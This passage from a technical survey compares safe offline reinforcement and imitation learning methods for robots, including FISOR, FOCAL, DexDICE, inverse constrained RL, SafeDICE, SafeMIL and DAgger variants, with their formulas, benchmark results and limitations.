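The policy, the two value estimates and the multiplier $\nu$ all change together, so a small error in one can spread to the others. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the method's instability to this coupling.

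Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) is the algorithm that Xu and colleagues tested on their half-CPO dataset. It deals with untried actions by treating them as unsafe and giving them a high estimated cost. It then counts future reward only where the estimated cost is acceptable:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{1}\left[Q_C(s',a') \le d\right] Q(s',a')$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a crude form of pessimism. Because one network estimates all the costs, artificially high costs for untried actions can also distort its estimates for recorded ones. If too many actions then look unsafe, the student has almost no reward to pursue.

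*COptiDICE* doesn't evaluate actions for a policy that keeps changing. It looks directly for the best distribution $\rho$ of time over state-action pairs:

$$\max_\rho\; \mathbb{E}_\rho[r] - \alpha D(\rho \,\|\, \rho^{\mathcal{D}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\rho[c] \le (1-\gamma)\,d$$

Further constraints ensure that some policy could produce $\rho$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ turns the limit on total cost into a limit per step. The solution gives each recorded step a weight $\rho/\rho^{\mathcal{D}}$, and the student clones the steps with those weights. The divergence $D$ discourages the student from relying on actions the dataset covers poorly, but it also pulls the student towards the dataset as a whole, which in DSRL includes a lot of deliberately unsafe behaviour.

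The constrained decision transformer (CDT) learns to predict each recorded action from the reward and cost that followed it. When the student is run, the operator sets a target reward and a target cost, and the program subtracts the student's actual reward and cost from these as the episode goes on. Demanding targets may match no recorded behaviour, in which case the network has to extrapolate and may favour the reward target over the cost target. Because CDT learns from recorded outcomes, it can also treat a risky shortcut as safe if the shortcut happened to turn out well in the data.

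### States from which safety is still possible

Zheng and colleagues designed *FISOR* to check whether any policy could avoid all further violations from the current state, rather than to balance reward against total cost. A robot heading for a hazard too fast to stop is already in an *infeasible* state, even though it has not yet incurred a cost.

Let $h(s)$ be negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The feasibility value is the worst future value of $h$ under the best available policy:

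$$V_h(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t)$$

A state is feasible if $V_h(s) \le 0$. FISOR learns an approximation from the recordings with the update

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\left(h(s),\, V_h(s')\right)$$

It estimates $V_h$ from the lower values among the recorded actions in each state, so it never has to evaluate an unrecorded action.

The student then clones the dataset with different weights in the two kinds of state:

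- In feasible states, it ignores actions predicted to lead to a violation and gives more weight to the remaining actions with high reward.
- In infeasible states, it ignores reward and gives more weight to actions that reduce the expected violation.

The policy is a diffusion model, a network that produces an action by removing noise from a random starting value over several steps. In use, it generates 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted danger.

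Zheng and colleagues tested the method with individual parts removed or replaced. The rule for infeasible states was the student's only instruction for getting out of such states. Without it, the normalised cost rose from 0.83 to 4.00 on the car's easier goal task and from 0.33 to 5.46 on the harder one. When they identified safe states by total predicted cost instead of feasibility, small estimation errors made large areas look unsafe, and the reward score fell from 0.73 to −0.33 on a task where a small car runs at speed.

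The discount factor limits how far ahead the method can see. Keswani and colleagues, whose method uses the same feasibility update, set $h$ to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, with $\gamma = 0.99$. For an unavoidable violation $k$ steps away, the update gives

$$V_h = 26\gamma^k - 1$$

This falls below zero once $k$ exceeds about 324, so the student would classify a state as feasible even if a violation was certain 400 steps later. This hardly matters for a small robot that can turn quickly, but it could matter for a slow, heavy vehicle.

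### FOCAL

*FOCAL* (Keswani and colleagues, November 2026) keeps FISOR's division of states but changes how the policy learns from the value estimates. FISOR weights each recorded action by the exponential of its estimated advantage divided by a temperature setting, and the exponential magnifies errors in the estimate. If the error has a standard deviation equal to the temperature, the variance of the weight is about 1.7 times its squared mean. If the standard deviation is twice the temperature, the variance is about 54 times the squared mean. Practical programs cap the weights, but then all actions at the cap get the same weight.

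FOCAL instead moves each action slightly in the direction that the value estimates favour. For a recorded action $a$ and the student's version $\hat a$, it minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 - \lambda_r Q(s,\hat a) \;\text{ in feasible states,} \qquad \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a) \;\text{ in infeasible states}$$

The squared distance keeps the student near the recording. With this objective, the bound on an update's variance grows in proportion to the variance of the value error.

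In use, FOCAL also proposes 16 actions, with less variety as danger approaches. It discards those it predicts to be unsafe and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. On the car's easier goal task, reducing the variety in this way gave a normalised cost of 0.80, compared with between 1.36 and 1.63 for three fixed levels of variety. FOCAL is also faster, needing 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

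The method depends heavily on its danger estimates. On three tasks, FOCAL had classified the action as safe in between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation in the same episode. Keswani and colleagues therefore do not claim to guarantee safety at each state.

### Scores on DSRL

Zheng and colleagues compared these methods on 26 DSRL tasks. They set limits of 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 for the other tasks, which were stricter than those Liu and colleagues had used. The table shows each method's average normalised costs, with reward scores in brackets.

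| Method | Navigation and speed limits (9 tasks) | Running and circling (8 tasks) | Driving (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 11.38 (0.38) | 10.63 (0.71) | 7.48 (0.59) | 0 of 26 |
| CPQ | 10.58 (0.02) | 5.28 (0.32) | 0.24 (−0.06) | 13 of 26 |
| COptiDICE | 5.94 (0.29) | 7.64 (0.55) | 10.26 (0.63) | 2 of 26 |
| CDT | 4.31 (0.50) | 2.09 (0.63) | 1.45 (0.25) | 8 of 26 |
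| FISOR | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.10 (0.39) | 0.25 (0.36) | 26 of 26 |

CPQ earned little reward in its 13 successes, scoring 0.08 or lower on every one. On all nine driving tasks, it earned less than the worst recorded episode. Yet it exceeded the limit 40-fold on the car's easier button task. Treating untried actions as unsafe had left some students earning almost no reward, and it had not made the others safe.

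FISOR aims for no violations, but its normalised cost of 0.83 with a limit of 10 means about eight unsafe steps per episode.

Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL with the same limits in 2026, but replaced two box-pushing tasks with two speed-limit tasks. FOCAL stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks and earned more than FISOR on 16 of them. Its average reward score was 0.47 on the Safety Gymnasium tasks and 0.54 on the running and circling tasks, compared with 0.33 and 0.39 for FISOR. On the driving tasks the two earned about the same, but FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.70 and FISOR's was 0.25. The scores for the older methods match those from 2024 wherever the tasks overlap, so they provide no independent check.

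"Within the limit" here refers to an average over three training runs. On the car's harder goal task, FOCAL's normalised cost had a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, one of the three runs must have had a cost almost twice the limit.

In 2026, Seo and colleagues retested several methods on all 38 DSRL tasks, with looser cost limits of 20, 40 or 80. COptiDICE stayed within the limit on 19 tasks, CDT on 20 and FISOR on 34. FISOR's largest failures were on the Point robot's circle tasks, with normalised costs of 3.94 and 2.23. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Keswani and colleagues had included the Point robot, so the perfect records they reported partly reflect their choice of tasks.

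Keswani and colleagues also removed half or three quarters of the episodes at random from four DSRL datasets. FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on all four, though sometimes much closer to it. For an ant-like robot running at speed, training on only a quarter of the data raised FISOR's normalised cost from 0.03 to 0.67. For a circling drone, it raised FOCAL's from 0 to 0.53. Random removal leaves the mix of safe and unsafe episodes roughly unchanged, so it tests the amount of data more than the range of behaviour. FOCAL also stayed within the limit on three tasks when trained only on the lowest-cost fifth of episodes.

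### A careful teacher and a fast teacher

All the methods so far need a recorded cost for every step. *DexDICE* (Seo and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this by using two sets of demonstrations, one from a careful teacher that may be slow and one from a fast teacher that may be unsafe. The careful teacher determines which actions the student may take, and the fast teacher determines which of those it should prefer.

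Let $\rho^S$ and $\rho^P$ be the distributions of state-action pairs for the careful and fast teachers. The student solves

$$\min_\pi\; D_{KL}(\rho^\pi \,\|\, \rho^P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{supp}(\rho^\pi) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(\rho^S)$$

The *support*, written supp, is the set of state-action pairs that a policy visits with non-zero probability. The constraint allows the student to visit any state-action pair that the teacher visits, however rarely.

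One decision shows why this is better than staying close to the careful teacher. The robot can take a slow road, a fast safe road or a road through a hazard.

| Policy | Slow road | Fast safe road | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful teacher | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Fast teacher | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Student penalised equally for distance from both teachers | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Student with the support constraint | 14% | 86% | 0% |

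Both students avoid the hazard, but the penalty also makes the first student copy the careful teacher's slowness. The support constraint removes only the hazard and otherwise keeps the fast teacher's preferences.

With continuous actions, no two recorded steps are exactly alike, so DexDICE has to estimate the support. It trains a network to distinguish the careful teacher's steps from a larger, unlabelled collection. The network scores each step, and a step counts as permitted if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold is set to reject about a fraction $\kappa$ of the careful teacher's own steps, normally 1%. DexDICE then calculates a weight for every step in the larger collection and clones the steps with those weights.

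### The zero-violation theorem

Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal version of this student never enters the unsafe region. Their main assumptions are:

- Every step in the careful teacher's support is safe.
- The steps used to set the threshold are independent draws from the careful teacher's distribution.
- The network's score has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every state-action pair, and typical safe steps score more than $2\varepsilon$.
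- The student never visits a state-action pair outside the larger collection's support.

The threshold must also be strict enough. For $n$ careful steps and a permitted failure probability $\eta$, the condition is

$$\kappa > \kappa_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}}$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the share of careful steps whose ideal scores are too low to separate reliably from unsafe ones.

The benchmark tests do not meet these conditions. Their "careful" episodes can have a total cost of up to 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so the permitted region can include steps inside hazards. The sample is also too small. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps give $n = 10{,}000$, and for a 5% failure probability the square-root term is about 0.0136, which is above the normal $\kappa$ of 0.01 even if $\kappa_0$ is zero. Consecutive steps from one episode are also not independent, which makes the effective sample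 smaller.

The trained policy also differs from the ideal one because it adds Gaussian noise to its actions, which gives every action some probability, including those outside the permitted region. Seo and colleagues can reduce this problem by moving each proposed action to a permitted one before the robot carries it out, but the robot may still reach a state where no action is permitted. The theorem gives a reason why the method might work, but the evidence for its safety comes from experiments.

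### DexDICE in simulation and on a robot

For each DSRL task, Seo and colleagues gave the student ten careful episodes, ten fast ones and the full dataset without its reward and cost labels. DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks. A version that penalised distance from the careful teacher stayed within it on 32, but earned less reward. Its average reward scores in the three groups of tasks were 0.27, 0.46 and 0.33, compared with 0.37, 0.59 and 0.50 for DexDICE.

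Three of DexDICE's seven failures were on circle tasks where fewer than 10% of the fast episodes were within the limit. When the two teachers have so little in common, the student has few fast and safe actions to choose from. (The number of successes equals that of filtered cloning in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but they used different limits and gave the filter the true cost of every episode.)

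Seo and colleagues then controlled the data more closely on six tasks, training careful teachers with PPO-Lagrangian and fast ones with PPO. DexDICE struggled to stay safe with only two careful episodes, because it could not estimate the permitted region. It also failed when only 5% of the fast teacher's episodes were safe.

The physical test used the wheeled robot described earlier. DexDICE learned from the ten careful runs, ten fast runs and 94 others by the same operator. It reached the goal in all ten trials, spent no time too close to an obstacle and took 16.9 seconds on average, less than half the time of the student cloned from the careful runs alone. The DexDICE student therefore outperformed its careful teacher without a recorded violation. But ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, and the arena contained only two obstacles.

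### A cost limit the teacher never had

A student can sometimes meet a cost limit that none of its teachers met. Suppose one teacher has a cost of 0 in the first half of a course and 20 in the second, while another has 20 in the first half and 0 in the second. If both pass through the same state halfway, a student that follows the first teacher to that state and the second teacher from there can finish with a cost of 0.

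A limit is easier to meet if it falls between the limits of two teachers. If the teachers have average costs of 10 and 80, a student can copy the second teacher in 21% of episodes and the first in the rest, for an average of about 25. This meets a limit of 25 in the usual sense, which is on average, although about one episode in five has a cost of about 80. If no combination of the recorded pieces can meet the limit, the student would have to use untried actions, and the argument about the two environments applies.

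Existing methods are much less reliable than these examples suggest. Zheng and colleagues tried three cost limits on three tasks and found that most methods with an adjustable limit responded erratically to changes in it. In some cases lowering the limit raised the final cost, as Haroon and Fleming also found with CDT.

FISOR and FOCAL avoid the problem by training without a numerical limit. Both are designed to prevent every violation, so they produce the same student whether the limit is 5 or 50, and a generous limit does not let that student earn more. DexDICE has no numerical limit either, because the careful demonstrations define what is allowed. Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage when rules change, because if a speed limit falls, only the careful demonstrations need replacing or relabelling, and the fast ones remain usable.

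## Can a student learn where the danger lies from safe behaviour alone?

DexDICE treats any action the careful teacher never took as off limits, including harmless ones. A student could earn more reward if it could distinguish the dangerous actions from the harmless ones. But when the recordings contain no cost labels and no violations, the only evidence of danger is what the teacher avoided.

This problem matters most when the teacher is a person, because anyone who trains a teacher with CPO has already written a cost function and can attach its values to the recordings.

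### Inferring a constraint from a detour

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers a cost function from the reward and the behaviour, reversing ordinary constrained training, which produces behaviour from a reward and a cost function. If a route would earn more reward and a competent teacher never takes it, the route is probably forbidden.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world a lion lives on it. The simulator contains no lion, so a robot trained there on reward alone crosses the lower bridge and would be eaten in the real world. The teacher knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge, and the method uses this detour as its evidence.

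Their method assumes a cost limit of zero, so every state-action pair is either permitted or forbidden. A neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ gives a value near 1 for permitted pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. The probability that the teacher produces an episode $\tau$ is

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \exp\left(\beta\, r(\tau)\right) \prod_t \zeta(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably the teacher picks high-reward episodes. An episode that breaks a constraint has a probability of about zero. The method looks for the network that makes the recorded episodes most probable, by alternating between a policy and a constraint:

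1. Train a policy in the simulator to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Run this policy and record its episodes.
3. Adjust $\zeta$ so that it rises where the teacher goes and falls where the policy goes. Places that both visit equally often cancel out.
4. Return to the first step with the new constraint.

The adjustment in the third step follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}\left[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\right]$$

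where $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of $\zeta$ over the episode. Training a new policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues adjust the network several times per policy, reweighting the old episodes to fit the new constraint. They stop when the old policy and the one implied by the new constraint have moved too far apart. They also penalise the network for forbidding things, to favour the smallest constraint that explains the recordings. (They describe the first step as constrained policy optimisation, but the algorithm is a Lagrangian method and not CPO.)

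They tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and a four-legged ant, which earned reward for covering distance. Both can move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade the area more than 3 units behind the start. Students trained with the inferred constraint performed as well as their teachers. The constraint learned from the ant also worked for a point robot with a different reward and for an ant with two disabled legs. Constraints learned by two simpler methods did not transfer successfully. Robots trained with them never entered the forbidden area but earned less than robots trained without any constraint, apparently because the learned constraints forbade too much.

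The test suits the method because the forbidden area is where an unconstrained robot would go. A teacher's avoidance of a place is much weaker evidence of danger if the place offers no reward.

### A grid with 64 explanations

The limits of the inference show up even in a grid of 12 cells.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | B | C |
| Row 2 | Start | D | Goal |
| Row 3 | E | F | H |
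| Row 4 | I | J | K |

A robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route through D takes two steps and earns 8. The teacher always goes Start, A, B, C, Goal, which takes four steps and earns 6.

If the teacher is competent and never breaks a rule, D must be forbidden and the cells on the teacher's route must be safe. The other six cells could each be safe or forbidden, which gives $2^6 = 64$ possible sets of forbidden cells. The teacher's route is the best available, or tied for best, under all of them.

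No good route passes through cells I, J and K. Any path through them takes at least six steps and earns at most 4, so a robot seeking reward would avoid them even if they were safe. More recordings of the same task therefore cannot show whether these cells are dangerous.

E, F and H are a harder case, because the lower route through them also earns 6. Under the probability model, the teacher's preference for the upper route is evidence that a cell on the lower route is forbidden. With $\beta = 1$, and counting only routes that never revisit a cell, the teacher takes the upper route about 42% of the time if only D is forbidden. If E is forbidden too, the teacher always takes the upper route, because no other route is left. Ten recordings of the upper route are therefore about 6,500 times more probable if E is also forbidden than if only D is.

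That reasoning is sound for a teacher that chooses at random between equally good routes. But a trained policy may have converged on one of them early in training, in which case the ten recordings give no evidence about E. The penalty for forbidding too much favours a smaller forbidden set whether or not E is dangerous.

The extra constraint does no harm as long as the student repeats the teacher's task, because the upper route stays open. If the goal moves to H, a student that wrongly believes E is forbidden as well as D must go through A, B, C and the old goal cell. This takes five steps instead of three, so the student earns 5 instead of 7.

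### When the teacher tolerates some cost

A teacher trained with CPO usually has a cost limit above zero. Suppose entering D has a cost of 1 and the teacher's limit is 0.1 per episode. The teacher's best policy is then to drive through D in 10% of episodes and go round it in the rest. A method that assumes hard constraints cannot explain these recordings. If D is forbidden, the episodes that pass through it are impossible, and if D is permitted, the teacher has no reason to avoid it in the other 90%.

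With a limit of 1 or more, the teacher drives through D every time. Its recordings are then identical to those of a robot in a grid with no danger, so no method could infer the cost from them.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, handle the intermediate case, where the teacher keeps a cost within a limit on average, as in a CMDP. Their method for learning this cost also alternates between two steps. The first finds the best policy under the current cost function and adds it to a collection. The second adjusts the cost function to raise the cost of the collected policies while keeping the teacher's average cost within the limit.

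In the grid, let $x$ be the learned cost of entering D and fix the limit at 0.1. The teacher enters D in 10% of episodes, so its average cost is $0.1x$, and $x$ can rise to 1 before the teacher breaks the limit. At $x = 1$, the student may enter D in at most 10% of episodes, as the teacher does. But if training left the teacher above its intended limit, so that it enters D in 15% of episodes, $x$ can rise only to 0.67, and the student may also enter D in up to 15% of episodes because the method treats the teacher's excess as allowed.

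Gaurav and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their procedure ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the teacher, provided that no other policy earns the same reward. The grid with hard constraints violates this condition because its upper and lower routes earn the same reward. The practical version also loses the guarantee because it raises the average cost across the collection of policies, which is easier than raising the lowest cost among them. Gaurav and colleagues report that it still converged in their experiments.

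### Several tasks, one set of dangers

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that safe behaviour can have multiple explanations by recording the teacher on several tasks. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If the danger stays the same while the goal changes, each task tests different parts of the environment.

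In the grid, suppose a second task runs from E to H and the teacher drives straight through F. This shows that E, F and H are safe and cuts the 64 possible sets to 8. A third task runs from I to K. If the teacher detours through E, F and H instead of crossing J, then J must be forbidden, and the only remaining set is D and J. Recordings of the first task alone, however many, could not have identified this set.

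Kim and colleagues set up the problem as a game. One player chooses a constraint that separates the students from their teachers as clearly as possible, and the other trains a student for each task under that constraint. For a single task, they prove that enough rounds produce a constraint under which the student earns at least as much reward as the teacher and is hardly any less safe. However, this need not be the true constraint. It may forbid everything the teacher didn't do, which would make it useless for a new task.

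They give two conditions for going beyond the recorded tasks. Under the stronger one, the recordings determine the true cost function completely, apart from its scale. This takes as many different optimal teachers as there are state-action pairs, or 48 for a grid with 12 cells and four moves. Each teacher must be one that would have earned more without the constraint, and no teacher's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. (The example needed only three tasks because it assumed that a cell is either safe or forbidden, whichever way the robot moves. The condition allows a separate numerical cost for every move in every cell.)

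The weaker condition doesn't require finding the true cost everywhere. If the recorded tasks and future tasks are random draws from the same distribution, a student trained under the learned constraint is nearly as safe as the teacher on average across tasks. The number of recorded tasks needed grows with the square of the episode length and quadruples when the permitted error is halved. The guarantee allows a high cost on an individual task, especially an unusual one. It also assumes that the teachers meet the constraint on average, but the CPO teachers in several of the benchmark tests did not.

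The main experiment used an ant-like robot in a simulated maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. Teachers trained with the true cost by a Lagrangian method performed ten tasks with different starting points and goals. The students trained without the walls, using only the teachers' recordings and the rewards. After one round, the students matched their teachers' reward and cost on all ten tasks. After more rounds, the learned constraint roughly reproduced the maze.

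A constraint learned from one task included nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. Learning improved when a single constraint had to explain all the recordings at once.

In simpler tests with one task, the method recovered a speed limit and a straight boundary almost exactly, but Kim and colleagues had specified which measurements mattered and that the constraint was linear. When they added noise to the teacher's actions, the method no longer found the exact constraint, although the student was as safe as its teacher and earned more reward.

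All these methods train new policies in a simulator while they learn the constraint, so they are not offline. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) instead infers the constraint from recordings with reward labels. This approach can be used where no simulator is available, but it cannot reduce the number of explanations that fit the recordings.

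### Learning from unsafe examples

Inverse methods need the reward, because without it they cannot distinguish a detour from an ordinary route. Other methods need neither reward nor cost labels. The student learns from a small set of episodes that someone has marked as unsafe and a larger, unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, subtract the unsafe behaviour from the mixture. Let $\rho^U$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the unlabelled data, $\rho^N$ the distribution in the unsafe examples and $\alpha$ the unsafe share of the unlabelled data. The safe behaviour is then

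$$\rho^{\text{safe}} = \frac{\rho^U - \alpha\, \rho^N}{1 - \alpha}$$

The student doesn't know $\alpha$, so SafeDICE sets it to the smallest value of $\rho^U/\rho^N$ over all state-action pairs, the largest value that keeps every probability non-negative after the subtraction. This estimate is accurate if unsafe policies often do something that safe ones almost never do. If safe policies do it at most 1% as often, the estimated safe distribution is within about 0.01 of the true one in total variation distance.

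The subtraction assumes that the labelled examples represent all the unsafe behaviour in the mixture. Suppose 60% of the unlabelled data comes from a teacher that always takes a detour. The other 40% comes from reckless drivers who split their time between hazard X (40%), hazard Y (40%) and the detour (20%). The labelled examples show only hazard X.

| Behaviour | Unlabelled data | Unsafe examples | Student |
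|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 68% | 20% | 80% |
| Hazard X | 16% | 80% | 0% |
| Hazard Y | 16% | 0% | 20% |

SafeDICE estimates $\alpha$ as $0.16/0.8 = 0.2$ and removes hazard X completely, but the unlabelled hazard Y becomes more common than in the data. Seo and colleagues found that SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of the 38 DSRL tasks, which they attribute to similar gaps in the unsafe examples.

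### SafeMIL and OSIL

*SafeMIL*, which Burnwal and colleagues published in November 2025, learns a cost function from the same two kinds of data. It compares a group of unsafe clips with a group of unlabelled ones, using 128 clips per group, each 5 or 10 steps long. Comparing single episodes would often mislead, because the unlabelled episode may be just as unsafe. SafeMIL trains a network to give the unsafe group a higher average cost than the unlabelled group, then clones the unlabelled episodes, with more weight on those the network gives a low cost.

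For each of six DSRL tasks, they used 50 unsafe episodes and 200 unlabelled ones. They report cost as the difference from a reference policy's cost, having trained that policy with COptiDICE on the true rewards and costs. They call this difference "normalised cost", although it does not involve a cost limit. The last column gives the average of the worst 20% of results.

| Task | Cloning | SafeDICE | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst 20% |
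|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Point robot, harder circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Point robot, goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
| Point robot, buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

On the speed-limit tasks, SafeMIL removed most of the excess safety cost and kept nearly all of the reward. It helped less on navigation. On the circle task, another method, which learned to rank unlabelled episodes above unsafe ones, had an excess cost of only 4.8. SafeDICE incurred a higher safety cost than plain behaviour cloning on three of the six tasks.

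A student with an excess near zero may still have exceeded a cost limit, because the reference policy may have exceeded it too. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on half of the DSRL tasks when Seo and colleagues tested it. The negative values on the button task show only that the students incurred less cost than this reference, and their worst results on that task were still about 97 above the reference's average.

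The unlabelled data were also easier to sort than real records would be, because they left out the episodes between the safest quarter and the least safe quarter.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, restored the intermediate episodes. They again used 50 unsafe examples per task, but the unlabelled set contained every episode with a reward above a cut-off, whatever its cost. The Point robot's harder circle task had 673 such episodes. The mean cost of the unlabelled data ranged from 39 on the goal task to 130 on the circle task, while that of the unsafe examples ranged from 84 to 616.

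OSIL also learns a cost function by comparison, but it then estimates the future cost of the student's actions and adds it to the cloning objective as a penalty:

$$\min_\pi\; -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[Q_C(s_0, \pi(s_0))\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ weights the penalty, which rises when the student's actions look more costly than the recorded ones. The first term relies on the recordings being worth copying, so OSIL needs high-reward data.

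Across the six tasks, the best competing method's cost was about 2.8 times OSIL's. This figure uses another scale, on which 0 is the cost of a constrained decision transformer trained with true labels and 1 is the highest possible cost, so it can't be compared with the SafeMIL table. It also has the same weakness, since Haroon and Fleming found that this kind of reference policy exceeded the limit on every goal and button task they tried.

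The other OSIL experiments give more evidence of what unsafe examples contribute. On the circle task, the student became steadily less safe as the number of examples fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, and less safe as more of them were mislabelled. With low-reward unsafe examples, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either task tested. The researchers suggest that a robot can fail in too many ways for 50 examples to cover, and that few of these examples showed the fast, dangerous driving that dominates the rest of the data.

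Careful examples, like unsafe ones, can substitute for cost labels. DexDICE uses careful examples, and it exceeded the cost limit on far fewer tasks than SafeDICE. A student that learns from unsafe examples may run into a danger they leave out, whereas one that learns from careful examples only loses reward if they leave out a harmless route.

### Fewer violations, or none

Keswani and colleagues came close to testing safe data alone when they trained FOCAL on the lowest-cost fifth of the episodes for three speed-limit tasks. The students stayed within the cost limit but generally earned less reward than students trained on all the data. FOCAL therefore does not need the extreme violations deliberately included in DSRL.

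But the selected episodes still had mean costs between about 10 and 19, and a fifth of an average speed-limit dataset is roughly 450 episodes, so each student would have trained on thousands of unsafe steps. Each of these steps also had a cost label, which the methods in this section lack.

FOCAL's formulas imply that if the last violations were removed from the data, a state at the edge of a hazard would get the same danger estimate as one in open space. The method scores every safe state at $h = -1$, so with no unsafe states recorded, the danger estimate $Q_h$ would also be $-1$, the safest possible value, for every recorded state and action. FOCAL would then train only the reward-seeking part of its policy, propose the widest variety of actions in every state and have no basis for rejecting any of them. The only remaining protection would be the term that keeps the student's actions close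 to the recorded ones.

A student trained only on safe behaviour might still be safe if the recordings covered its route well and it copied them accurately. Keswani and colleagues had too few violation-free episodes to test this.

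## What can be added when the data do not make the student safe?

When recordings alone leave a student unsafe, its designers can let it consult the teacher, train it further under a cost limit, block some of its actions or test it before use. All of these except blocking actions require the student to act before anyone knows whether it is safe, which gives up the main attraction of offline learning.

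### Asking the teacher during training

Cloning errors compound because the student reaches states that the teacher's recordings don't include. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, adds those states to the data:

1. Record the teacher and clone it.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those states.
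4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new student on everything.
5. Repeat from the second step, and finally keep the student that does best on validation data.

One test of DAgger used the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher. The program always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recordings never showed what to do when Mario was right up against one. The cloned player often got stuck there, and more recordings of the same kind did not help. DAgger's early students presumably got stuck too, but the teacher then labelled those situations, and later students learned to get out of them.

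The guarantee improves on the one for cloning. After roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_S) \le J_C(\pi_T) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

As before, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher then takes over. The new term $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected states, including those that only students reached.

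For 1,000-step episodes and $u = 20$, $uT$ is 20,000 rounds. This version of the theorem assumes unlimited episodes in each round and a strongly convex training objective, which neural networks generally don't have. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, cautions that the bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data.

Results in practice can be much better. Ross and colleagues taught a program to steer a racing kart on a track floating in space, collecting one lap of about 1,000 data points per round. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off, whereas training the program to clone more of the human driver's laps did not improve its driving.

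The kart fell off the track many times while it was learning, but this harmed nobody because the game put it back. If a real vehicle learned this way, the early students' mistakes could injure its passengers and anyone nearby.

The teacher's answers may also be unreliable. A teacher trained with CPO can label millions of states with little computation, but it may respond badly in states it has not visited since early in its training. Human teachers can be unreliable too, since drivers steer poorly when their steering has no effect on the car (Zhang and Cho, 2016, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

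### Letting the teacher take over

Zhang and Cho proposed SafeDAgger, in which the teacher drives whenever a second network predicts that the student's steering will differ from the teacher's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The program adds the states where this happens to the training data.

They tested it in a car-racing simulator. The student saw only camera images, while the teacher was a hand-written program with full information about the road and other cars. Even the first cloned student drove perfectly with this safeguard, and the teacher drove only 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it. After three rounds of further training, the student drove perfectly by itself.

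The second network predicts the student's disagreement with the teacher, which is not the same as danger. The student and teacher can steer very differently and both be safe, for example when they pass an obstacle on opposite sides, but even a small difference in steering can be dangerous at the edge of a hazard. The network also takes its input from the student's image-processing layers, so it may miss an obstacle that the student has failed to detect.

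*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. The student proposes an action, and the teacher takes over if its own policy gives that action a probability density below a threshold $\eta$. The student learns from both its own driving and the teacher's interventions.

They bound the expected discounted number of failures during training by

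$$\frac{p_T}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\right)$$

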